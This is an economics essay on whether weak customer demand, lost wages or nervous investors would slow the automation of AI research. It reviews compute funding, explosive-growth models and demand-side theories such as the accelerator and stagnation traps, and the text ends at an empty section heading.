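# Would weak demand slow the automation of AI research?

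## How AI research is paid for, and where demand enters

AI companies now use their own AI systems for part of the research that produces the next generation of AI. Better systems could do better research and so produce still better systems, which might speed up progress. This research needs computing power, or "compute", which is expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Most of that money comes from customers and investors. The research might slow down if customers buy less, if workers who lose their jobs to AI stop spending, or if investors stop expecting a profit. Economists disagree about how much any of this would matter.

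### The research loop and its inputs

Automated AI research is research and engineering on AI systems done by AI systems, with little or no human labour. It is often called "recursive self-improvement", which causes confusion. According to a note from METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, some people use the name for any feedback from AI into AI research, and others only for a process that runs without humans. The plainer term "research feedback loop" covers every case in which better AI does more or better AI research, which produces better AI.

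*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into steps. Humans and AI systems look for better algorithms. Better algorithms raise "algorithmic efficiency", so training a model of a given quality takes less compute. Between 2019 and 2026, they cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700. Efficiency and training compute together determine how capable the next model is, and the next model joins the search for better algorithms.

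Human researchers still choose many of the questions in AI research and judge the answers. They need experimental compute to try ideas out, and training compute for the run that produces a finished model. Inference compute runs finished models, and doubling the amount used for research keeps about twice as many AI systems working on it. This use of compute is growing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

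Most of what AI companies spend on research computing goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models that were never released. The sample is small, and the estimates have wide error bars. Still, a laboratory short of money could apparently cut a lot before it had to cancel a release, and most of those cuts would fall on the experiments that the loop depends on.

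A shortage of one input can also limit what the others contribute. A thousand AI researchers with good ideas but no free chips will have to wait. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and all three sorts of compute as possible bottlenecks. A laboratory can buy more of most of these, so the pace of its research can depend on how much money it has.

### Where one dollar goes

Suppose a company pays one dollar to use Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The cloud provider keeps a share, but Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue and records the provider's share as a sales and marketing cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains.

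Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale gives a rough idea of where its revenue goes. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55 cents of each dollar (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the compute bill went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). So at least 27 cents of each dollar paid for research and development, and at most 18 cents for serving customers. Staff, the cloud providers' share and other costs came to slightly more than the remaining 45 cents, which left an operating loss of about four cents per dollar of revenue.

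OpenAI's revenue from customers didn't cover its costs in 2024, so investors had to make up the difference. The company had revenue of around $3.7 billion that year and spent about $5 billion on research and development compute alone, according to an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

Both companies have mostly rented their compute, so their research money goes next to the data centre's owner. A data centre with one gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers make up 60% of its total cost, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The chip makers and their suppliers (memory alone is 63% of the component cost of AI chips) are paid early, but the owner recovers its money slowly and needs customers to still be there in later years. In Epoch AI's cost model, every dollar spent on servers and networking has to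 bring in about 24 cents a year. The whole site costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Investors fund AI research by paying for hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one deal in which lenders led by funds of the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy racks of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments go to the lenders. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when more of these chips go into use, has promised to cover losses on most of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Anthropic uses the chips both for research and to serve customers, and revenue from those customers repays the lenders.

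Sometimes an AI company's investor is also its supplier, so money it invests can come back as revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and may add up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. This money buys real chips and experiments, but for Amazon to earn a return, someone other than the two companies eventually has to pay.

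Cunningham and colleagues write that most AI lab budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. For Anthropic, this is now truer of its expansion than of its daily operations, since customers come close to covering its operating costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that the company has about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. Most of the difference has to come from future sales or new investment.

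### The software loop and the economic loop

Some improvements can be made without waiting for that money. The quickest part of the research feedback loop is the "software loop", which improves algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts its main delay at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. New chip designs take many months to reach a data centre, and new chip factories take years to build.

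In the "economic loop", more capable AI earns more revenue or raises output, which pays for more compute, which makes AI more capable. This can happen within a single company, through its revenue, or across a whole economy, through GDP. Cunningham and colleagues consider the company version "self-evidently" under way already, and expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

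Comparing the two takes one piece of economics. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a one percent change in another causes. If a 1% more capable model brings in 0.5% more revenue, the elasticity of revenue to capability is 0.5. To get the strength of a loop, you multiply the elasticities along it. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI progress keeps speeding up by itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers, when roughly this holds:

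software loop + training compute and data that revenue buys + research compute that revenue buys > 1

The software term multiplies the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to AI capability by the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. It then adjusts for how much harder or easier discoveries get as they accumulate. Demand enters through the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability, which is in both revenue terms.

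Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the software loop contributes 0.8 and the two revenue terms together contribute 0.3. The sum is 1.1, so progress accelerates. If customers become half as willing to pay for better models, the revenue terms shrink to 0.15, the sum drops to 0.95, and the acceleration fades. If the software loop contributed 1.2 instead, progress would keep accelerating even if customers lost all interest in better models. If it contributed only 0.3, even doubling customers' willingness to pay would not make progress accelerate. Weak demand can therefore end the acceleration only when the software loop's contribution is in a middle range.

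The formula assumes that purchases of compute rise one-for-one with revenue, but if investors are nervous, purchases can fall behind revenue even when sales are fine. Even a fixed stock of chips requires someone to keep paying the lease and the power bill.

### When sales limit output

A fall in demand does not always reduce what a company sells. Suppose a laboratory can serve 100 customers and 130 want to buy. If 20 of those 130 lose interest, it still serves 100. Economists call its output supply-limited. If only 80 want to buy, a fifth of the capacity has no customer, and output is demand-limited.

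Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand in the spring of 2026, and that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Ordinary software companies rarely have this problem, but with AI, ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Laboratories also have to buy capacity before they know how many customers will come, so a shortage can turn into a glut. A glut might even help research for a while, because a laboratory can run experiments on leased chips that its customers aren't using, as long as it has the cash to keep paying for them.

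The same distinction applies to a whole economy. Aggregate demand is total spending on consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. If it falls short of what the economy could produce, factories and offices stand partly idle. AI could cause such a shortfall by lowering the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to wages and other pay for work. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, argue that automation raises potential output but moves income away from workers, who spend a large part of any extra dollar they earn. If a worker would spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and a shareholder 40, moving a dollar from wages to profits cuts consumption by 50 cents, unless other spending replaces it. Building data centres is investment, so the AI boom adds to aggregate demand while it lasts.

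### Three problems that share a name

People use "demand constraint" for at least three different problems:

1. A laboratory shortfall: one laboratory's revenue does not cover its compute bill.
2. A spending slump: aggregate demand falls, for instance because wages fall.
3. Poor returns: AI sells, but investors expect too little profit to fund the next round.

Each can happen without the other two. Picture a laboratory that earns $12 billion a year and pays $10 billion for compute.

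If a rival brings out a better model and the laboratory's revenue drops by $5 billion to $7 billion, the laboratory has a shortfall and cuts its research. But its customers have moved to the rival, which now earns that $5 billion and can rent the chips the laboratory gives up. Research across the industry may therefore hardly change.

Suppose instead that employers across the country replace office staff with AI. The former staff stop eating out and put off buying cars, so total spending falls. But the employers pay the laboratory more than before, say $15 billion, and investors are delighted. AI research then has plenty of money despite the slump, at least until the employers' own sales suffer.

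In the case of poor returns, the laboratory is back at $12 billion and households are spending as usual. The next data centre would cost $50 billion, but competition has pushed prices so low that investors expect to get back only $40 billion over its lifetime, so they decline to fund it. The laboratory can keep paying its current bill indefinitely, but it cannot grow.

There are hints of each outside the toy example. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to rivals' better models. Its corporate customers have also begun to object to the cost of AI. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and found that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The evidence for a spending slump is so far mostly theoretical. The evidence on returns is mixed.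 The Information has called capital, not compute, the main bottleneck, in connection with a panel of executives from firms that rent out AI chips. Based on the Anthropic deal, Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. In October, shares in three AI cloud companies fell by more than 30% as investors compared spending with revenue.

### Three views, and what counts as slowing

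One view is that supply determines how fast the economy grows. Growth then depends on how much compute, labour and knowledge there is, and everything the economy can produce will be sold. Restrepo (2025) describes a long run of this kind, in which output keeps growing with compute while the labour share falls to zero. A second view is that demand determines growth, because firms add capacity only when they expect to sell what it produces. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, aleximas asks who will buy the extra output once wages have collapsed, and whether firms that foresee weak demand will keep investing. A third view is that using AI to improve AI needs little outside money, because automated researchers running on existing chips could improve the software fast enough by themselves.

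The disagreement is about slowing as well as stopping. Investors who have doubts tend to charge more for funding before they refuse it. In the Anthropic deal, lenders charged 8.5% on the part of the debt without Broadcom's promise and 5.75% on the largest part with it. They would also get the 5.75% part back sooner if things went wrong. Tighter funding could also slow the growth of spending. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year, which would make it 16 times as large in two years. If funding allowed it only to double each year, the same increase would take four years. Research would continue the whole time, but with compute budgets that arrived up to two years late.

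## The view that supply sets the pace: models of explosive growth

Economists who study growth over decades usually assume that everything produced gets sold. Most research on AI and "explosive growth" comes from this tradition. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the term for output growth of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent world average. Other economists use it for any growth whose rate keeps rising.

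A firm can use its profits to buy more machines, but it can't use them to create more people. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that no other input as important as labour has this limit, and that AI able to replace workers would remove it. Income from output would pay for AI workers, whose own output would then pay for more of them. If they could also do research, each of them would also become more productive over time.

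Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the main models and found that fully automating production would speed up growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. They are less sure about automating research alone, which might have only a moderate effect in the long run or a bigger effect than anything else they reviewed.

### Research that speeds itself up

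Take software. Let S stand for how good AI software is, and suppose it improves according to this equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Economists call this an idea production function. The left side is the speed of improvement. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, which is S^(−β). Everything therefore depends on β, which measures how much harder the next improvement gets as software improves. If S starts at 1, the solutions look like this:

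| β | S at time t | Time taken by each successive doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + t | 1, 2, 4, 8, … |
| 0 | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, … |
| −1 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, … |

With β = 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With β = 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. With β = −1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times then add up to 1, so S becomes infinite at time 1. Economists call this a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so in practice growth would speed up until something outside the equation stopped it. More generally, growth slows if β is above zero and explodes if it is below.

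For a fixed team of human researchers, the usual estimate of β is above zero, which means research gets harder and it takes more and more people to keep up the same pace.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest step in a long history of automation. They showed that automating research could raise the growth rate or, under certain conditions, produce a singularity.

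In a simple version of these models, if AI does a fraction f of the research tasks, a 1% improvement in software adds about f% to the research effort. This counteracts the rising difficulty of research, so the β in the equation becomes β − f. If β is 0.7 and AI does half the tasks, the new value is 0.2 and growth still slows down. If AI does 90% of them, the new value is −0.2 and growth explodes. The tipping point is where f/β equals 1.

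### The condition for a whole economy

Better chips and higher output feed back into AI research as well. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these loops into one model and found that growth becomes explosive when

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The symbols mean the following:

- f_Y is the fraction of tasks that AI does in producing ordinary goods and services.
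- f_S, f_H and f_A are the fractions of research tasks that AI does in software, in hardware (chips) and in technology for the rest of the economy.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how quickly research gets harder in each of those three fields.
- α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is the labour share.

The condition closely resembles the one from Cunningham and colleagues, but uses the output of the whole economy instead of AI companies' revenue.

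A rough derivation starts from the total amount of AI work available, which is the number of chips times the quality of each chip times the efficiency of the software. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of those three growth rates. Suppose AI work is growing by 10% a year and AI does half of all software research. AI's contribution then makes effort on software research grow by 5% a year. If β_S is 1, software efficiency improves by 5% a year as a result, which accounts for half of the original 10% growth in AI work. The same reasoning applies to chip research.

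The other two terms cover the number of chips, which rises in step with output. AI workers raise output directly, which gives the term f_Y. AI research on general technology also raises output, and its term is divided by the labour share, which makes it larger, to account for the extra investment in machines that better technology brings. AI work grows faster in the next round if all the contributions add up to more than the original 10%, and more slowly if they add up to less.

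Davidson and colleagues set β_S at 1 for software, β_H at 0.2 for chips and β_A at 3.1 for the wider economy, with a labour share of about 0.6. The low β_H means that chip research gets harder only slowly. Trammell and Korinek support such a figure with evidence that the efficiency of chips grew about five times as fast as the workforce improving them, which implies a β_H of about 1/5. The high β_A means that research in the wider economy has much worse returns.

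With these numbers, a task fraction counts once in production, once in software research, five times in chip research (1/0.2) and about 0.54 times in general research (1/(0.6 × 3.1)). Dividing 1 by the total weight gives the fraction of tasks that AI would have to do:

| Where AI does the work | Total weight | Fraction of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
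| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% reaches the threshold but does not pass it |
| General research only | 0.54 | Out of reach |

These thresholds are low, and they depend heavily on a single estimate, that β_H is 0.2. If β_H were 1, the total weight of the four sectors would drop to 3.54, and AI would have to do 28% of all tasks instead of 13%. The estimate may be too low because, as Trammell and Korinek note, it attributes all the progress in chips to chip research, which is right only if the industry gained nothing from advances elsewhere.

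Software research sits at the threshold, so a small error in estimating β_S could change the conclusion about whether software alone could cause an explosion. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that put it slightly on the explosive side. Forethought gave about even odds that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gave 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The chip production loop, which has the highest odds, also depends most obviously on continued chip purchases.

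Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. In the condition for explosive growth, full automation of software research contributes 1. The 5% elsewhere adds another 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from chip research. So a small amount of automation outside software tips the model into explosive growth. The simulation assumes this automation, so it isn't a forecast of when AI will do all software research.

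### How much investment would be worthwhile

In the derivation above, spending on chips rises with output because the economy always spends the same share of its income on them. In Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), that share is chosen by a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who stands in for every household and company. The planner repeatedly divides the world's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips and data centres, research on chips, research on software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner aims to make household consumption as valuable as possible over time, counting later consumption for less. The economic loop runs through the whole world economy, and building too quickly costs extra.

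Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would take over much of that work. Bringing such AI forward by even one year might be worth tens of trillions of dollars, so a very large upfront investment can make sense.

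Epoch AI noted when it launched the model that the investment comes before AI produces much of value. The model's planner builds data centres because they will be useful later, and doesn't need current sales to secure a loan. A real AI company has to persuade someone to fund it in the meantime.

In the model, growth accelerates sharply long before AI can do every task. Once AI can do 30% of tasks, the economy may grow by more than 20% a year. For growth to pass 30% a year, AI must automate between 50% and 70% of tasks. With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a result that Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

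Three changes to the model were meant to make its growth less extreme. The first has the planner value research at only a tenth of its true return, to represent companies that can't capture the full value of their discoveries because competitors copy some of the results. The second has the planner expect even odds that AI will never get beyond 30% of tasks. The third assumes that people who lose their jobs to AI never move to other work. With all three changes, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

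Discounting the value of research barely changes the starting figure for investment. Adding the doubts about automation lowers it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone was spending. Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why the gap is so large. They suggest regulation, taxes on AI profits, the cost of robots and conformism among investors, and admit that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI.

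That last step is hard to accept because investment is the one quantity in GATE that anyone could check against reality right away, and it is off by a very large factor for reasons its builders can't determine. Epoch AI cautions that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. The safer reading is that spending far more than today would be worth it if AI can eventually do most work and whoever pays for it gets the benefit. GATE doesn't address whether real investors would get that benefit, because its planner owns everything.

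The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, pointed out that complete markets would reach the same result as the planner, apart from the spillovers of research. Markets are complete only if people can trade and insure against every future event in advance, which is a strong condition. Golub suggested adding "wedges", meaning taxes, subsidies and other distortions that push investment away from the planner's choice.

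### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

Most criticism of these models comes from economists who also think in terms of supply. They mainly object that some tasks will resist automation and hold back the rest. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses but the same number of nurses can't treat many more patients. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply with a calculation. Let f now be the fraction of tasks that AI can't do, and let ρ measure how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others, where more negative values mean worse bottlenecks. If AI makes all the other tasks practically free and people move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. With values they consider pessimistic, 25% and −2, it still rises eightfold.

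An eightfold rise amounts to 30% growth a year only if it happens within about eight years, so the reply works only if automation is quick. Davidson and colleagues attach a similar condition to their own result, saying that bottlenecks don't overturn it if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This leaves considerable doubt, because how fast companies put AI to work is disputed.

Another objection is that research may have worse returns than the estimates suggest. Trammell and Korinek note that some experiments may have to happen one after another, in which case adding researchers helps only up to a point and growth reaches a limit. They reply that AI systems may be easier to combine than people are. Human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly, while a laboratory can build one larger AI system or run many copies of its best one. Erdil and Besiroglu add that explosive growth doesn't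 strictly need better technology. If AI workers are cheap enough, making more of them could be sufficient.

Trammell and Korinek also raise the less discussed possibility that AI needs information that only ordinary economic activity produces, such as records of how people do their jobs. Even a vast number of brilliant AI researchers would then run short of this information unless the rest of the economy grew too. If they are right, a slump would hurt AI research in a way that extra funding couldn't fix, because the missing data would have come from sales and work that never happened.

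Some supply-side models also have a poor returns problem. In these models, a company invests in research because a better product earns it a temporary monopoly. If innovation speeds up, the next company's product arrives sooner and the monopoly gets shorter. In the extreme case, it lasts no time at all and nobody has a reason to pay for the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones include a model in which partly automating research makes growth fall because inventors can't keep their customers for long enough, even though those customers have plenty of money.

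Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, from regulation to the laws of physics, and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They gave the objections more weight in combination, and put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AI that can do most or all work arrives.

### What the models assume about buyers

None of the nine objections is that people might be unable to pay for what the economy produces. The closest is that people may prefer a human therapist or teacher, but that concerns what they want to buy, not what they can afford. One reply is that AI systems might own property and buy things themselves, which would make human tastes matter less. There is otherwise little discussion of who would be buying or with what income.

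GATE represents demand only through an accounting constraint that consumption plus the four kinds of investment can't exceed output. The planner always has a use for more of both, so nothing goes unsold. Epoch AI lists the simple treatment of demand among the model's limitations, along with the absence of prices, wages and interest rates. In one version of the model, workers who lose their jobs never find another. They stop producing, but nobody loses an income and cuts back on spending, because the model has only one representative household, which receives everything the planner sets aside for consumption.

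Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about cheap AI workers makes the link between saving and investment easier to see. The economy saves a fraction s of its output, and all of it goes into machines and AI workers. They calculate that output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate that an AI as capable as an average American worker would cost about $15,000 if it needed as much computation as a human brain. That requires a saving rate of at least 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country. If chips and other equipment lose 30% of their value each year, the required rate rises to about 40%, which some East Asian countries have managed. Chips that last only three years lose value at about that pace, so the higher rate may be more accurate.

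This formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of weak investment. Suppose households still save 20% of output, but only half of that money goes into new machines because companies see no buyers for more goods. Using 10% in the formula lowers the maximum cost of an AI worker from $15,000 to about $5,600. Erdil and Besiroglu use a halving time of about two and a half years for the price of computing. At that rate, falling prices would make up the difference in roughly three and a half years. In this calculation, weak investment would therefore delay explosive growth but wouldn't prevent it. The delay would likely be longer than that, since falling chip prices also depend on investment.

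Explosive growth in these models also depends on investment holding up as wages fall. Trammell and Korinek give two reasons why it might. First, people who live off capital tend to save more than people who live off wages, so moving income from workers to owners could raise the saving rate. It could also lower the rate if the owners are mostly retired people who want to spend their money soon. Second, they show that under standard assumptions, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the explosion. As technology improves, the return on each dollar invested grows faster and faster, and at some point almost anyone would rather invest than spend, unless people get so rich that they lose interest in having more later.

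For both reasons, lost wages speed up growth in a supply-side model instead of slowing it. In the earlier example, moving a dollar of income from a worker to a shareholder cut consumption by 50 cents. In a supply-side model, those 50 cents are saved and pay for data centres, so the economy makes fewer restaurant meals and more chips. This is possible in theory, since Trammell and Korinek describe models in which machines that build machines drive rapid growth even though the production of consumer goods still depends on human labour.

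However, the return in their argument is the number of new machines that a machine can build in a year, whereas investors care about the money that those machines bring in. Savings become a data centre only if a company expects to find buyers for what the data centre will produce, and companies that base investment on sales growth (the accelerator) may decide not to build. A model in which all saving automatically becomes investment can't show how often that would happen.

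The condition from Davidson and colleagues can at least show what would happen if spending on chips stopped rising with output, but companies still replaced old chips with the best new ones. The terms for production and general research would drop out, because production and general research contribute by making the economy rich enough to buy more chips. The terms for software and chip research would remain, and the fraction of tasks that AI has to do for growth to become explosive would rise from 13% to 17%. In the case from the six-year simulation, the sum would fall from 1.33 to 1.25, so growth would still become explosive, but later.

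On these numbers, it would be a much bigger problem if companies stopped buying new chips altogether than if their chip budgets stopped growing. Better software improves every chip already in use, but a better chip design has no effect until somebody buys the chip. Without purchases, the term for chip research would also disappear and the sum would fall to 1. Growth would then be steady instead of explosive, and only until the old chips wore out.

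## The view that demand sets the pace: accelerator and demand-limited growth models

Companies can cut their orders for new equipment, such as chips, even while their sales are still rising. Economists who think demand sets the pace of growth have known this for more than a century, and they begin their case with it. They also argue that firms do less research when the market for the results is small, and that an economy can stay below its potential for decades because people expect it to. If all of this applied to AI, weak sales could slow the research feedback loop at several points at once.

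### Why orders can fall while sales rise

A bakery with two ovens needs a third to sell 50% more bread. If it then sells the same amount every year, it never needs a fourth, even though business is good. This is the accelerator, the principle that investment depends on the growth of sales, not on their level. Clark (1917) wrote in *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* that "new construction depends upon acceleration".

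To get the formula, say a firm needs v dollars of equipment for each dollar of yearly sales, Y. This year it needs equipment worth v × Y_t. It already owns v × Y_(t−1), which was enough for last year's sales. It has to buy the difference, plus replacements for whatever wore out:

I_t = v(Y_t − Y_(t−1)) + replacement

Take an AI company that needs two dollars of compute for each dollar of yearly revenue, and loses a fifth of its equipment to wear each year. All figures are in billions of dollars:

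| Year | Revenue | Compute needed | New investment | Replacement | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | | | |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 150 | 300 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 4 | 175 | 350 | 50 | 60 | 110 |

In year 4, revenue still rises by 17%, but new investment halves because the increase is $25 billion instead of $50 billion. Total orders fall by less, about 21%, because a larger stock of chips needs more replacements. If a third of the chips wore out each year, total orders would fall by only 10%. The short life of AI chips therefore weakens the accelerator effect, as long as owners replace them on time.

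Clark (1934), in *Typical Cycle Patterns*, calculated how slower growth in the number of cars in use affects production when cars last seven years. If that number normally grows by 10% a year, production stops rising as soon as growth slips to 8.1%. During the Great Depression, American car production fell by nearly 75% between 1929 and 1932, while the number of registered cars fell by only a little over 9%. Drivers kept their old cars for longer, so factories lost replacement orders as well as orders for additional cars. A data centre owner who is short of money can likewise keep using old chips.

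The effect can also travel up the supply chain. Armstrong (1954) points out in *The Acceleration Principle* that the accelerator links each stage of production to the one before it. In the example, the chip makers have built enough capacity to fill $140 billion of orders. When orders drop to $110 billion, they have no reason to build another factory, even though their customer's revenue is at a record high.

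Even so, the company's stock of compute grows by 17% in year 4, after doubling in year 2 and growing by half in year 3. For AI research, the accelerator model mostly predicts slower growth in compute. Compute would shrink only if revenue fell, or if revenue stopped growing and owners also put off replacing old hardware.

### How a fall in orders spreads

One company's spending is somebody else's income. If people spend 50 cents of each extra dollar they receive, a dollar of data centre construction leads to another 50 cents of spending, then 25 cents, and so on, for a total of $2. Economists call this the multiplier, and it also applies to spending cuts. The $30 billion drop in orders in the example would cut total spending by $60 billion, unless something else offset it, such as lower interest rates or government purchases. An AI company's slowdown could therefore cause a wider fall in spending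 that hurts its own customers.

In 1939, Paul Samuelson put the multiplier and the accelerator into a single model. Extra spending raises income, higher income raises consumption the year after, and growing consumption makes firms invest, which raises income again. Imagine that the government starts spending an extra $1 billion every year. People spend half of any extra income, and firms invest one dollar for each dollar by which consumption grows. Compared with before, income is then higher by the following amounts, in billions:

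1, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 2.25, 2, 1.875, …

Income falls after year 4, without any outside shock, because consumption stops growing and firms therefore stop investing. It eventually settles at 2. If firms invested three dollars rather than one for each extra dollar of consumption, the swings would grow over time instead of dying out.

A supporter of the supply-side view can accept nearly all of this, because the economy in the example ends up where the multiplier alone would have put it, and the accelerator only makes the path bumpier. To argue that demand sets the pace over decades, economists have to show that weak sales damage something that doesn't recover on its own. Research is the obvious candidate, since next year's discoveries build on this year's.

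### Does research follow the market?

The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in a 1966 book that the size of the market determines how much gets invented. He showed that sales and innovation tend to rise together. But a good invention also generates sales, so the causation could run the other way.

Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), got around this problem by looking at drugs and the American baby boom. When an unusually large generation reaches middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take will grow, regardless of what happens in the laboratories. Acemoglu and Linn worked out how much people of each age use each category of drug and held those patterns fixed. They could then calculate how much population and income alone would have changed each market, and compare this with the number of new drugs the US regulator approved.

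A potential market that was 1% larger came with about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics. This effect seems implausibly strong in large part because of how the market was measured. When the potential market grew by 1%, actual sales seemed to grow by about 4%. The elasticity with respect to actual sales is therefore around 1, so a market with twice the sales gets about twice as many new drugs.

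Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much lower elasticity, 0.23, which works out to one new drug for every $2.5 billion in extra revenue. They had sales data from fourteen countries instead of just the United States, and used deaths from each group of diseases, along with national income, to isolate changes in demand that new drugs hadn't caused. They suggest that new drugs compete with each other and push down profits, or that companies have already found the drugs that were easy to find.

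If a market shrinks by half, an elasticity of 1 means half as many new products, but an elasticity of 0.23 means only about 15% fewer. The lower estimates seem more reliable because Dubois and colleagues measured revenue directly, and they report that earlier studies of new drugs mostly found elasticities of around 0.5.

Research effort may react more strongly than results do. Blume-Kohout and Sood, in a study reviewed by Dubois and colleagues, found that early-stage clinical trials rose by 2.8% for each 1% increase in the market after Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began to subsidise prescription drugs. Part of the reason may be that the companies had more cash immediately as well as better prospects. A fall in sales would likewise leave an AI laboratory with less cash as well as worse prospects, and the loss of cash would matter if the laboratory found it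 expensive to raise outside money.

These estimates are an unreliable guide to AI, however, because they come mainly from comparing one kind of drug with another. They show that companies move research towards growing markets, as an AI laboratory might move staff from image generation to coding because coding sells better. If all AI sales fell together, laboratories would have no better AI market to move to, and the drug studies don't directly measure how much research would disappear in that case.

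### How a slump could become permanent

Benigno and Fornaro (2015), in *Stagnation Traps*, use the link between sales and research to explain how an economy could get stuck. In their model, it happens like this:

1. People expect slow growth, and therefore lower incomes in future, so they spend less now.
2. Firms sell less and make less profit.
3. With lower profits to win from a better product, firms do less research.
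4. Productivity grows slowly, and the pessimists turn out to be right.

Normally, the central bank would break this circle by cutting interest rates until people started spending again. In a stagnation trap, interest rates are already about zero, so the bank can't cut them further. The same economy could also have full employment and fast growth if people expected it.

Benigno and Fornaro compare Japan before and after its crash in the early 1990s, and the United States and the euro area before and after 2008. Growth in labour productivity roughly halved in all three places. Yearly spending on research, as a share of firms' existing research capital, fell by 25% in Japan, 6% in the United States and 4% in the euro area. These declines are in the direction the theory predicts, but a drop of 4% or 6% seems too small to explain more than a fraction of such a large slowdown. Benigno and Fornaro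 also cite studies that attribute weak investment after 2008 mainly to low expected demand, which is better evidence for the accelerator than for a research trap.

A permanent trap is also unlikely during an AI boom. In the model, one can arise only if interest rates would be low even at full employment. People who expect AI to make them much richer want to spend some of that money now, which pushes interest rates up and gives the central bank room to cut rates. The risk would be greater if AI disappointed people and they stopped expecting fast growth. Benigno and Fornaro show that a subsidy for innovation can then restore full employment, but only if it is large enough to change what people expect.

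### A demand limit in a model with AI

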